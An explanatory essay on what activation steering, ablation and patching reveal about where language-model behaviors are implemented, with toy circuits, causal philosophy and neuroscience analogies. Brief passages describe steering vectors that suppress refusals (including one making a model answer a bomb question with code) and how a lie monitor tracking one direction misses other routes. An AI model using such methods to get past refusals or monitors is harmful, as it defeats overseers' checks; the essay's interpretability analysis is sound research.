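# What activation steering shows about where a behavior is implemented: sufficiency, necessity and localization

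## Steering, ablation, patching and the meanings of "localized"

Activation steering changes a language model's behavior by adding a vector to the numbers the model computes internally as it runs, without changing the prompt or the model's weights. A suitable vector can make a model refuse a harmless request, answer a harmful one, or take on a different tone. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study the computations inside neural networks, use steering both to control models and as evidence about how they work. When adding a vector produces a behavior, whether the vector marks the place where the network implements that behavior depends on what one means by a place in a network.

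### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one. A stack of layers (96 in GPT-3) then revises these lists. Finally, a matrix converts the list at the last position into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A token with a higher logit is more likely to come next.

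Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between token positions, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which processes each position separately. A head assigns a weight to each position up to the current one, takes a weighted sum of information from those positions, and adds the result at the current one. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, point out that the choice of positions and the choice of what to copy are separate computations. The MLP multiplies a position's list of numbers by one matrix, passes each of the resulting numbers (the neurons) through a nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix. Heads, MLPs and neurons are all components, the parts of the network that compute something.

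Components do not hand their results down a chain. Each one adds its output to a running sum, the residual stream, and every later component takes its input from that sum. If h₀ is the initial list for a token, and aₖ and mₖ are the outputs of the attention heads and the MLP in layer k, then after three layers the stream holds

h₃ = h₀ + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂ + a₃ + m₃

An activation is the list of numbers in the residual stream at one layer and one token position. A component "reads" from the stream when it multiplies an activation by its input weights (leaving out a rescaling step before each layer's input), and "writes" to the stream when it adds its output. That output stays in the sum unless another component writes its negative, so a head in layer 30 can read what an MLP wrote in layer 2. Elhage and colleagues give the stream a width of hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands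 in large ones, while a single head often works with only 64 or 128.

An activation with n numbers is a point in n-dimensional space, and a direction is a vector of length 1 in that space. The dot product r·h measures how far the activation h extends along the direction r. Individual coordinates of the residual stream have no special status, because rotating the whole stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. Researchers therefore look for directions, and they often assume that a concept corresponds to one, meaning that moving an activation along r strengthens or weakens the concept, and r·h roughly measures how strongly it is present. In the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) regard this linear representation hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings. Other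 concepts seem to need several interacting subspaces or a curved surface.

### Three interventions

Many steering vectors start from a comparison. A researcher collects inputs that have some property and inputs that lack it, records the activation at the same layer and position for all of them, and subtracts one average from the other:

v = (mean of h over inputs with the property) − (mean of h over inputs without it)

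In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) used the difference in means to get a vector for refusal from 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts. They computed a candidate vector at each layer and at each token position after the user's instruction, then kept the one that performed best, which came from layer 15 in Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 in Qwen 3 8B. Subtracting one mean from the other removes what the two sets of prompts have in common but keeps all the differences between them, which may include more than the property of interest.

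Steering adds the vector, scaled by a number α, to the activation at the chosen layer:

h → h + αv

The network then computes its remaining layers as usual. A positive α pushes toward the property and a negative α pushes away from it. Cheng and colleagues add the vector at every token position in both the prompt and the generated text.

Directional ablation erases one direction and leaves the rest of the activation alone. With r = v/‖v‖, the steering vector scaled to length 1,

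h → h − (r·h)r

Erasing the direction r from the activation h sets r·h to zero, whatever its value was before. A later component can write along r again, so one erasure may not last. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) repeats the erasure throughout the middle third of the network. It also gives a version for several directions at once, which subtracts the activation's projection onto the subspace they span.

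Activation patching needs no such vector. It replaces an activation in one run with the activation from a run on another input. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt while overwriting, say, the output of one MLP with the saved version, and checks whether the logits move from "Rome" toward "Paris". Repeating this for every MLP gives a map of which ones matter to the difference between the prompts. The effect of patching a set of components S is

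effect(S) = M(normal run) − M(run with S overwritten)

where M is a score such as the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris". Both prompts are English sentences about where a landmark stands, so the patch leaves that information in place, whereas setting the MLP's output to zero could disturb it as well. Patching can run either way, to see whether a behavior comes back (denoising) or whether it breaks (noising). A researcher can patch something as small as one neuron, or copy the entire activation at a site, which is whole-state patching. Such a copy carries everything specific to one pair of inputs, while steering adds the same vector in many contexts, a contrast that *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) draws.

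### A worked example in three dimensions

Suppose the residual stream had only three dimensions. Two harmful prompts give the activations (3, 1, 4) and (1, 5, 2), with mean (2, 3, 3). Two harmless prompts give (1, 0, 3) and (1, 2, −1), with mean (1, 1, 1). The difference in means is v = (1, 2, 2). Its length is √(1 + 4 + 4) = 3, so the unit vector is r = (1/3, 2/3, 2/3).

A new activation, h = (5, 1, 1), has extent (5 + 2 + 2)/3 = 3 along r. Steering with α = 2 gives (5, 1, 1) + (2, 4, 4) = (7, 5, 5), whose extent along r is (7 + 10 + 10)/3 = 9. Ablation subtracts 3r, which is (1, 2, 2), and leaves (4, −1, −1), whose extent along r is (4 − 2 − 2)/3 = 0. Whole-state patching replaces (5, 1, 1) with the activation that another input produces at the same site, for example (2, −1, 0).

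| Intervention | Resulting activation | Extent along r | Remainder, with r taken out |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (5, 1, 1) | 3 | (4, −1, −1) |
| Steering, α = 2 | (7, 5, 5) | 9 | (4, −1, −1) |
| Directional ablation | (4, −1, −1) | 0 | (4, −1, −1) |
| Whole-state patching | (2, −1, 0) | 0 | (2, −1, 0) |

Ablation and this particular patch both set the extent along r to zero, but the patch also changes the remainder, which later layers use too. Unlike ablation, steering shifts every activation by the same amount. For example, the activation (2, −1, 0) has an extent of zero along r. Steering changes it to (4, 3, 4), which has an extent of 6, while ablation would leave it unchanged.

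An extent of 9 is also well above what either harmful prompt produced (about 4.3 and 5), so steering at this strength puts the network in a state that none of the example inputs led to. In the real experiments in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026), the calibrated steering vectors were likewise much larger than the models' natural activation changes.

### Four senses of "localized"

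A behavior is localized in few dimensions if, at some site in the network, it varies along one direction or a handful of them and the rest of the activation makes little difference. Wang and colleagues measure something close to this, the smallest number of directions that can reliably both induce and suppress a behavior. For refusals of harmful requests, one direction was enough in both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. For refusal in general contexts, such as when an instruction tells the model to decline everything, even five did not give reliable control.

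Another meaning is few writers: only a few components put the signal into the stream. One direction can carry the sum of small contributions from all over the network, so few dimensions do not imply few writers. *Steering Awareness* (2025) has a likely case. It concerns models that detect vectors injected into their own activations. The effects of different injected vectors drifted toward a common "detection direction" over successive layers, yet ablating the five top-contributing heads at any given layer changed the detection rate by less than 3%. (Later components may have made up for the missing heads, which would make the writers look more numerous than they normally are.)

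In the "few readers" sense of "localized", only a few components respond to the signal once it is present. Cheng and colleagues found that roughly a tenth of the connections from the steering layer onward were enough to recover 85% of a refusal vector's effect. That is about 900 connections in Gemma 2 2B and 16,100 in Qwen 3 8B, so whether it counts as few is partly subjective.

Lastly, a behavior might depend on few weights, so that deleting them would remove it. It is hard to choose what to count, because a network's weights form one long vector with no obvious division into parts. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) describes methods that search for a division into pieces that add up to the full set of weights, with as few pieces as possible mattering on any particular input. A behavior could depend on a single such piece and still involve many individual weights.

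A behavior can easily have some of these properties without the others. Suppose a 40-layer model praises the user whenever the user has stated an opinion. In each of the first 30 layers, the MLP detects the opinion and adds 0.1 along a direction r, so that r·h reaches 3. A single head in layer 32 reads r·h and, if the value is 2 or more, raises the logits of words of praise. The signal occupies one dimension and only one head reads it, so deleting that head's weights would end the praise. But the MLPs that write the signal are spread across three quarters of the model's layers. Deleting any one of them lowers r·h only to 2.9, and the praise continues until eleven are deleted.

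A second model with the reverse design has one writer and many readers. One MLP in layer 3 adds 3 along r, and thirty later heads read it, each slightly raising the logits of the praise words. In both models, adding 3r after layer 3 produces flattery on a prompt with no opinion in it, and erasing r at every layer removes the flattery on a prompt with an opinion. Telling the models apart would therefore require interventions on the components themselves.

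In a real network, a behavior can be concentrated in one range of layers and still be written by many of them. Agarwal, J. and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, studied mistakes in which a model writes a plus for a minus, or the reverse, in the middle of otherwise correct mathematics. In all five open models they tested in full, the push toward the written sign usually peaked in the last quarter of the layers. In Llama-3.3-70B, subtracting a single "sign direction" flipped 13 of 14 held-out errors in which the model had wrongly written a minus during integration by parts. The same intervention flipped almost no errors in Phi-4, although the push peaked in the last quarter of the layers for 97% of its clear-cut sign errors on matrix determinants. About 15 of Phi-4's layers wrote the sign redundantly, and the written sign led the alternative by a median of 17.8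 logits, several times the margin in the other models.

### From a steering result to a location

The inference at issue is that if adding v produces behavior B, the network implements B at v. Few researchers would say this outright, but Agarwal and colleagues describe a common practice that comes close. Researchers find components that seem responsible for a behavior, edit the network there, and treat the resulting change in behavior as validating the localization. The Phi-4 result from Agarwal and colleagues counts against the converse inference, that knowing where a behavior is implemented tells you where an intervention will change it. It doesn't settle whether a successful intervention reveals where the behavior is implemented.

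In steering work, "localization" often means something more modest than any of the four meanings above. According to Barez and colleagues, it usually means finding the layer or token position where steering or measurement works best. That describes the intervention, and it could be true whether one component produces the behavior or thirty do.

A successful addition shows that something downstream responds to a push along v and that this response leads to B. Barez and colleagues therefore treat steering as evidence of causal influence, but not as an explanation of the mechanism by itself, because the push may act on several features at once or work through an unintended pathway. They add that a direction that steers refusal may not be the network's only representation of refusal, or a complete one.

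The distinction matters to anyone who wants to monitor or remove a disposition in a model, such as a tendency to lie. A monitor that tracks r·h can work no matter how many components write along r. It fails if the model can also lie by a route that bypasses r, and a steering experiment on r gives no information about such routes. Removing a behavior by deleting weights requires that the behavior depend on few weights, preferably ones that little else depends on. If a developer traced the first imaginary model's flattery to one of its 30 MLPs and deleted that MLP, the model would flatter exactly as before.

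## What adding a part and removing a part can each show

Deleting one of the thirty MLPs from the imaginary flattering model changed nothing, while adding 3r made the model flatter a user who had stated no opinion. Yet the MLP does have something to do with flattery, and r is not all there is to it. Toy circuits are enough to show how each result could mislead someone who saw only that one.

### Restoring a behavior and breaking it

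Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish two directions of patching. Both need a clean prompt, on which the model shows the behavior, and a corrupted prompt, on which it does not. Denoising copies an activation from the clean run into the corrupted run. If the behavior comes back, that activation was sufficient to restore it. Noising copies an activation from the corrupted run into the clean run. If the behavior breaks, the original activation was necessary to maintain it. Although the two procedures mirror each other, they can give different results for the same circuit.

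Heimersheim and Nanda describe a made-up circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace". A neuron in the second layer responds to the mixture of the two words there and raises the logit of "Prize". Nothing else in the network matters, and the corrupted prompt consists of random words. In noising, overwriting any one of four parts makes "Prize" disappear: the initial lists of numbers for the two words, the head's output and the neuron's output. In denoising, restoring a single part brings "Prize" back only if that part is the neuron's output. Restoring the head's output, for example, brings "Nobel" to a position that now holds a random word, but the neuron also needs "Peace" there.

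Restoring the neuron's output works because that number comes from the clean run, where the neuron received all its inputs, including the head's contribution. Someone who only denoised would describe a one-neuron mechanism and miss the other three parts. In Heimersheim and Nanda's terms, denoising finds a cross-section of the circuit, a place that all the relevant information passes through. Adding a steering vector in a middle layer is similar. If it works, the later layers can produce the behavior from there, but the result doesn't show how the signal normally reaches that layer.

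### AND gates, OR gates and adders

The Nobel neuron behaves like an AND gate, which is on only if both inputs are on. An OR gate is on if at least one input is on, and an adder outputs the sum of its inputs. Let the inputs a and b both be 1 in the clean run and both be 0 in the corrupted run.

| Gate | Clean run (a = 1, b = 1) | Noising a (a = 0, b = 1) | Corrupted run (a = 0, b = 0) | Denoising a (a = 1, b = 0) |
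|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Adder | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the AND gate, noising either a or b turns the output off, so noising finds both inputs. Denoising either input alone leaves the output at 0, so denoising finds neither. In the OR gate, denoising finds both inputs because each can turn the output on by itself. Noising finds neither, because when one input is noised the other keeps the output on. Both tests find both inputs of an adder.

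Denoising a and noising b put the gate in the same state, with a = 1 and b = 0. The two experiments differ only in which run the researcher compares that state with. Removing b therefore also shows whether a is enough.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, prove that noising and denoising both recover all the inputs of adders, but only noising recovers all the inputs of AND gates and only denoising recovers all the inputs of OR gates. Most automated searches for circuits rely on noising, so they tend to miss redundancy. Some find only one input of an OR gate, and which one they find depends on the order of the search. If the gate has inputs a and b and the search overwrites a first, the behavior doesn't change because b still works, so the search discards a. Overwriting b then breaks the behavior, so the search keeps b as if it were the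 only cause.

Chen and colleagues used both noising and denoising on GPT-2 small, with sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". They labeled a connection between components an AND input if they found it only by noising, an OR input if they found it only by denoising, and an adder input if they found it by both. As a check, they cut one or two connections into the same component. Cutting one AND input did about as much damage as cutting two, cutting one OR input did little damage, and cutting two adder inputs did much more damage than cutting one. The OR gates almost always joined components with the same function, while the AND gates usually joined components with different functions.

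Adders contributed much more to the output than the other two types, which is reassuring for anyone who has run only one of the tests. The labels are somewhat fragile, though, because some adders get mislabeled as AND gates if the noising search keeps many more connections than the denoising search. Chen and colleagues dealt with this by keeping about the same number of connections in each search.

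Many cases fall between AND and OR. The head in the flattering model needs any twenty of the thirty MLPs. Noising or deleting one MLP does not stop the praise, and denoising one raises r·h only to 0.1, which is too low to produce praise. All thirty MLPs therefore look irrelevant when either test is applied to them one at a time.

Heimersheim and Nanda warn that yes-or-no scores such as accuracy can mislead in this way. Many real contributors can look unimportant because none crosses the threshold alone, or one can look solely responsible because it happened to push the result over it. They recommend continuous scores. In the flattering model, measuring r·h would reveal each MLP's contribution of 0.1, so a steering direction can help find the components that write to it even when steering along it does not.

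### An oversized push

Suppose a unit fires when a + b is at least 2, and a and b are normally 0 or 1, so the unit normally acts as an AND gate. If both are 0, setting a to 1 doesn't make the unit fire, but adding 2 to a does. A researcher who tried only the larger change would report that a is sufficient, but this holds only for values of a outside its normal range.

The same push works on b. When both inputs are on, noising either one turns the unit off. The researcher could therefore report that a is sufficient, that b is sufficient, and that the unit needs both. These claims cannot all be true under the same conditions, because if a's signal were enough, the unit would not need b. Here "sufficient" refers to a = 2, while "necessary" refers to a = 1.

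In a real network, then, if adding a vector at one site produces a behavior, but removing a parallel signal (one that neither feeds that site nor depends on it) breaks the natural behavior, an obvious possible explanation is that the added vector was too large. Steering is particularly prone to this problem because researchers choose the α that works, which often makes the change far larger than a natural one. Patching is less prone to it because every value it inserts comes from a real run, though it may still combine values that never normally occur together.

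### Sufficient, given everything else

Barez and colleagues define a component S as sufficient for a behavior if the behavior occurs when only S is active. Their test is denoising, but in a denoising experiment every other head and MLP is also running, on a different input, and the behavior may well depend on many of them. The test therefore establishes something weaker than sufficiency as they define it.

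The philosopher J. L. Mackie worked out the weaker notion for ordinary causes. Mackie (1965), in *Causes and Conditions*, considers a house fire that experts blame on a short circuit. The short circuit was not necessary for a fire, since an overturned oil stove could have started one. It was not sufficient either, since nothing would have burned without flammable material nearby, or with a working sprinkler in the right place. But together with the flammable material, the missing sprinkler and so on, it was enough, and those other conditions would not have been enough without it. Mackie calls such a cause an INUS condition: "an insufficient but necessary part of a condition which is itself unnecessary but sufficient". In symbols, the result P occurs exactly when

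(A and X) or Y

where A is the short circuit, X is everything it needed to start the fire, and Y stands for all the other ways a fire could start. Neither A nor X is enough alone.

For steering, let P be a refusal and A the push along v. X contains whatever turns the push into a refusal: the later components that respond to it, those that form a grammatical sentence, and the final matrix that produces the logits. Y contains every other route to a refusal. Suppose the model answers a harmless prompt normally but refuses it when a researcher adds v. Without the push, X was in place and the model did not refuse, so A made the difference and no complete alternative in Y was present.

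Mackie stresses that one can know that A caused P without being able to say what X and Y are. A successful steering experiment usually leaves us in that position. It doesn't show whether the behavior has few readers, which depends on X, or whether the behavior needs the direction, which would require every alternative in Y to involve it too.

What counts as a cause also depends on which cases we compare, a range Mackie calls the causal field. In his example, exposure to radiation may explain why a man has skin cancer now but did not have it before, but it cannot explain why he has cancer when other men with the same exposure do not.

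The choice of prompts determines which components patching can find. Heimersheim and Nanda compare a prompt that asks which country Angela Merkel leads with one that asks the same about Joe Biden. Patching between them can find components that deal with who the leader is. It will not find components that establish that the answer should be a country, because those do the same thing on both prompts. A difference in means has the same limitation, since it cancels whatever the two sets of prompts share, even if the model needs it to refuse.

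### Necessary, compared with what?

Mackie also discusses a crime committed by Smith and Jones. If they had not committed it, the head of their organization would have sent others, so the crime would have happened anyway. But of the sets of conditions that could have produced the crime, only one was complete that day, and it included them, so Mackie says that they were "necessary post factum". He contrasts this with the case of a man shot by a firing squad, where two bullets pass through his heart at once. Neither bullet was necessary even after the fact, and people hesitate to say that either one caused the death.

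Ablating an attention head can leave a behavior intact even when that head normally contributes to it. Another head may take over only when the usual one is removed, which is one form of self-repair, or two heads may have been doing the same work all along. Ablating a head that was never involved gives the same null result. Comparing the second head's output before and after the ablation can help distinguish a backup head from a redundant one, since a backup head's contribution grows after the ablation, while a redundant head was already contributing before it.

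Two common kinds of ablation can also give different results about whether a part is necessary. Suppose a unit fires when a + b is at least 1.5. Each input is normally 0 or 1, and is 1 about half the time. When both are 1, replacing a with zero lowers the sum to 1, and the unit stops firing. Replacing a with its average value, 0.5, lowers the sum only to 1.5, and the unit still fires. Heimersheim and Nanda slightly prefer the average, since zero has no special meaning for most activations, but they generally recommend patching from a corrupted prompt over either.

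Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that interpretability research inherits the strengths and weaknesses of the counterfactual theory of causation, on which C causes E if E would not have happened without C. The theory misses redundant causes, like the two bullets, and dependence does not always carry along a chain of events. In an example Mueller takes from the philosopher Ned Hall, a boulder rolls toward a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The survival depended on the ducking, and the ducking depended on the boulder, but the survival did not depend on the boulder, because the hiker would also have survived without it.

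So showing that a component writes along r, and that erasing r stops the behavior, does not show that the behavior depends on the component. Both facts hold for each of the thirty MLPs in the flattering model, yet the behavior does not depend on any one of them. Mueller cites Joseph Halpern's conditions under which, if B depends on A and C depends on B, C also depends on A. It is enough that B lies on every path from A to C and that A alone can move B to any value B can take. The direction r meets the first condition, but each MLP fails the second because it can move r·h by only 0.1.

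One way around this is to study one link at a time. An earlier study of Pythia 70M, a small language model, had found a circuit for continuing numbered lists. The circuit included a layer 3 feature that promotes the next item in a sequence, but none of the earlier features that feed into it. Mueller repeated the search, measuring effects on that feature's activation instead of on the model's output. This revealed a chain of earlier features, with layer 0 detecting particular numbers, layer 1 detecting sequences of numbers and layer 2 detecting increasing sequences. But the resulting circuit is bigger and messier, and some of its features (one was active inside citations) may have little to do with the behavior in general.

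### Average effects and counterfactuals

In the position paper *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue that necessity is a different kind of claim from the one that most patching experiments support. They use Judea Pearl's "ladder" of causal questions, in which evidence from one rung does not establish a claim on the next rung up. In their refusal example, the question on the bottom rung is whether activations predict refusal. On the middle rung, it is whether changing the activations changes how often the model refuses. On the top rung, it is what change would have made the model refuse a particular prompt that had tricked it into complying.

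A typical patching experiment is on the middle rung. Where S is a set of components and y is the output, it establishes that

average over prompts of p(y | S changed) ≠ average over prompts of p(y | S unchanged)

The claim that S is necessary is about a particular prompt x₀:

y(x₀, S removed) ≠ y(x₀, S intact)

An average doesn't show how S affects individual prompts. If ablating S stops 20 refusals and causes 20 others, the refusal rate stays the same even though the ablation changed the outcome on 40 prompts. Similarly, if S passes a sufficiency test on 60 of 100 pairs of prompts and a necessity test on 60, it could pass both on anywhere from 20 to 60 pairs.

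Joshi and colleagues call running both noising and denoising "one practical step" toward closing the gap. How much of the gap this closes depends on how researchers report the results. With a language model, they can observe individual counterfactuals by running the same weights on the same prompt, with the same random seed, once with S and once without. This is impossible in medicine because a doctor cannot both treat and not treat the same patient. If researchers report the results for each prompt, the part of the gap that comes from averaging disappears.

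A claim about what a model does without a part S is incomplete until someone specifies what replaces S and what stays fixed. After an ablation, later components could recompute their outputs or keep their original ones, and the two choices can give different answers. Joshi and colleagues treat as open the question of when patching in a transformer amounts to a true counterfactual. Passing a sufficiency test also doesn't show that S is the only mechanism. For example, each input to an OR gate passes the test.

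*Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) reports results example by example for models that take both images and text. The answers were capital cities, and some interventions targeted components related to the country, the reasoning step before the capital. In one setting, restoring these components recovered about 85% of the answers, but the components were both necessary and sufficient in only 15% of examples. So in roughly 70% of examples, restoring them recovered the answer but replacing them did not destroy it. This could be because the model has redundant routes to the answer or because the removal was incomplete. The 85% figure alone would probably lead readers to greatly overestimate the components' importance.

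Interpretability papers often use stronger language than their experiments support. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 papers and found that about half could be read as making a stronger causal claim than the method allowed. For instance, a paper might report a patching result by saying that a component "encodes" something, or that the researchers had found "the circuit". That count depends on how one reads such words, and they attribute the mismatch to the field's unsettled vocabulary, not to unreliable findings.

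### Stimulation and inactivation in the brain

Neuroscientists faced the same problem, and optogenetics lets them test both sufficiency and necessity in the same brain region. They genetically alter neurons so that light switches them on or off. *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* (Denny, Lebois and Ramirez, 2017) reviews experiments in which the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus, could drive recall without being needed for it. Silencing the region in rodents impaired the formation of new memories but not the recall of old ones. Activating 4–6% of its cells, chosen because they had been active while the animal learned to fear a place, made the animal behave as if it remembered.

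Silencing only the 6–9% of dentate gyrus cells that had been active during learning impaired recall, while silencing a similar number of random cells did not. Switching off a small part of the region therefore did more harm than switching off the whole region. Activating most of the region also disrupted memory. To explain these differences, Denny and colleagues point to the number of cells, their history, and the timing and length of the intervention, and note that other brain areas can take over when one is silenced. They suggest asking under what conditions the dentate gyrus is necessary, rather than whether it is necessary.

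They also accept a common criticism of the stimulation experiments. The dentate gyrus almost certainly does not recall a memory by firing tens of thousands of cells together 20 times a second for three minutes. In their view, such experiments reveal how memory *can* work, which may not be how it *does* work, and they compare them to hotwiring a car. The engine starts, but the thief has learned little about the ignition. Natural patterns can matter, too. In a neighboring region, CA1, stimulation at 20 pulses a second failed to bring back a memory in one experiment, while another succeeded with 4, a rate close to a rhythm that researchers had recorded during natural recall. (A third experiment succeeded at 20 after labeling a much smaller share of cells, so the rate was not the only thing that mattered.)

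An intervention may not do what its name suggests. Bernard (2020), in *Optogenetics*, describes how light meant to activate certain inhibitory cells can reduce their activity, because of feedback from the surrounding circuit. Cells silenced by light may all fire together as soon as the light goes off, so an apparent effect of the silencing could come from this burst. Interpretability researchers can check what an intervention did more easily, because they can read every activation afterward.

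Experiments on hearing have found something close to an OR gate. *What can we learn from inactivation studies?* (Slonina, Poole and Bizley, 2022) discusses a study that inactivated two areas of auditory cortex separately and together. The severe loss of sound localization that researchers had often attributed to the primary area appeared only when both were off. Whether auditory cortex was necessary also depended on the task. Without it, animals were very bad at telling rising tones from falling ones when both covered exactly the same frequencies. They did much better when the ranges only partly overlapped, probably because they could use the first or last frequency as a shortcut. A language model may have similar shortcuts on some prompts and not on others.

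*Interpreting and validating complexity and causality in lesion-symptom prognoses* (Seghier and Price, 2023) quotes Paul Grobstein's view that a lesion experiment can show that a circuit is sufficient for a behavior, but never that it is necessary, even though removing a part is the standard test of necessity. If an animal still performs a task after a lesion, the remaining circuits must be sufficient for it, just as removing input b from an OR gate shows that input a is enough. If the animal fails, the lesion may have disturbed a distant circuit that could otherwise have produced the behavior. Karl Lashley had found that animals often recovered lost abilities after a change of context, or even after a second lesion. In those cases, the first lesion cannot have removed the only circuit capable of the behavior.

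Seghier and Price agree with Grobstein about cases where the effects of damage change over time, differ between individuals or depend on context. In other cases, they think one can sometimes infer necessity. By that standard, language models are easier to study than brains, because their weights do not recover between experiments and copies of a model are identical. But the effects of damage can still depend on context, since a model may refuse different prompts through different mechanisms.

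## How an added vector changes behavior, and why many vectors do it equally well

In Mackie's terms, adding a multiple of v causes a refusal only together with the conditions X, which include all the later layers. If the added vector is small, a single matrix describes how those layers transform it, and it follows from this matrix that many other vectors would have had the same effect as v.

### The first-order account

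Let h be the activation at the steering site, and let o(h) be the list of logits that the rest of the network computes from it. The Jacobian J is a matrix of slopes: the entry in row i and column j is the rate at which logit i rises as coordinate j of the activation rises. For a small α,

o(h + αv) ≈ o(h) + αJv

Now take a vector n that J maps to zero. For any number β,

J(v + βn) = Jv + βJn = Jv

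Adding βn changes the steering vector v but not the output. The vectors that J maps to zero make up its null space, and any multiple of any of them could be added to v without a visible effect on behavior.

For example, suppose activations have two coordinates and we only measure the logit of "Sorry" minus the logit of "Sure". Let J = (2, 1). Adding v = (1, 1) then raises this score by 2 + 1 = 3, while adding n = (1, −2) changes it by 2 − 2 = 0. Each row of the table adds a multiple of n to v. The last column gives the cosine of the angle between the resulting vector and v, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for orthogonal directions and −1 for opposite ones.

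| Added vector | Change in score | Length | Cosine with v |
|---|---|---|---|
| v = (1, 1) | 3 | 1.41 | 1 |
| v + n = (2, −1) | 3 | 2.24 | 0.32 |
| v + 2n = (3, −3) | 3 | 4.24 | 0 |
| v + 3n = (4, −5) | 3 | 6.40 | −0.11 |

The vector (3, −3) is orthogonal to v and works just as well, but it is three times as long. If we shorten it to the length of v, it becomes (1, −1) and raises the score by only 1.

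In a real model, J has a row for every token in the vocabulary and a column for every dimension of the activation. There are more tokens than dimensions, so J may have no null space apart from the zero vector. But if a researcher studying politeness gives each output a single score instead of comparing every logit, 100 prompts yield only 100 numbers. When activations have 4,096 dimensions, v can change along at least 3,996 independent directions without affecting any of those numbers to first order. J differs from prompt to prompt, so a change that doesn't affect these scores may affect the scores on other prompts.

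The approximation can also fail when the added vector is large. Later components rescale an activation before they use it, roughly by dividing it by its length. Suppose an activation has length 3, and steering adds an "invisible" vector of length 4 at right angles to it. The total length becomes 5, so after rescaling, the original activation's contribution is three fifths as large as it would have been without steering.

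### Testing whether different vectors are equivalent

In *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) use the null-space argument to prove that behavior alone cannot single out one steering vector. The proof relies on a local linear approximation whose error grows as α². They also claim that more prompts would not help, but this requires a null space shared by all prompts, which they assume and do not measure.

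*On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* reports experiments on Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B with five traits: formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. For each trait, the experiments compared text generated under v, a difference-in-means vector from a middle layer, with text generated under v + v⊥, where v⊥ is a random vector orthogonal to v. Most of the differences in trait scores were small. The abstract of a workshop version of the paper says the altered vectors were 95–100% as effective as the originals.

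This is weak evidence unless v⊥ was large relative to v. v⊥ had length 1, but Venkatesh and Kurapath do not give the length of v. If v had length 10, adding v⊥ would rotate v by less than 6 degrees and lengthen it by half a percent. The text would probably change little even if J had no null space.

Truthfulness and agreeableness also fit the claim poorly. On the kind of prompts that had produced v, their scores under v and v + v⊥ differed by about 0.7 standard deviations. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this to higher variance in the classifier's scores for these traits. But they divide the difference by the standard deviation, so higher variance would by itself make the standardized difference smaller.

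A separate test of the logits used a v⊥ as long as v. Adding it to v moved the logits between 0.54 and 1.05 times as far as v itself had, so random directions had a substantial effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasize a different ratio, the distance between the logits under v and v + v⊥ divided by the distance between the logits under v and an unrelated random vector. It was below 1 every time, and they take this as support for equivalence, but the ratio can be below 1 without any null space. If v, v⊥ and the random vector all move the logits equally far in unrelated directions, the first distance is the side of a square and the second is its diagonal, so the ratio is 1/√2, or about 0.71. The five ratios for Qwen ran from 0.67 to 0.73.

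They also estimate that activations in the middle layer occupy about 60 of 4,096 dimensions in Llama and 130 of 2,048 in Qwen. These figures count the dimensions along which activations varied over 200 prompts, which, as they acknowledge, may not be the dimensions that later layers respond to. With 200 activations, the count could not exceed 199 for any model.

Lastly, Venkatesh and Kurapath compared difference-in-means vectors with vectors from principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which data vary most. The cosines between the two ranged from −0.54 to +0.32, yet the trait scores were similar. This could be because different vectors change the trait equally well, or because neither vector changes it. Venkatesh and Kurapath write that their vectors reliably shifted behavior, but they do not report trait scores for unsteered text. That baseline matters most for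 the pairs with negative cosines, because those vectors point in partly opposite directions.

The algebra does not imply that any vector will work. *Angular Steering* (2025) tested a method that rotates activations within a plane. It found little or no effect in five of six models when two random directions defined the plane.

Vectors that work can still differ in their side effects. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared directions at strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on neutral text by the same amount. For sentiment, the best direction lay between the difference in means and a direction optimized for detecting sentiment. It steered 27–56% more strongly than the difference in means, but this advantage shrank or vanished when they used matching texts for detection and steering.

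### Hundreds of orthogonal vectors that produce code

In 2024, researchers found more than 800 mutually orthogonal vectors that each made a small chat model, Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, respond with computer code, even to a question about building a bomb. They started with one such vector at layer 8, then used gradient descent to find another that was orthogonal to it but produced nearly the same activations at layer 16. They repeated the search, keeping each new vector orthogonal to all the earlier ones. The model's activations have 2,048 dimensions, so 800 vectors is about 40% of the maximum number that could be mutually orthogonal.

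The new vectors had a length of about 20, compared with 7 for the original. When the researchers shortened some of them to 7, the model refused as usual. The vector (3, −3) in the two-dimensional example also stops working when shortened.

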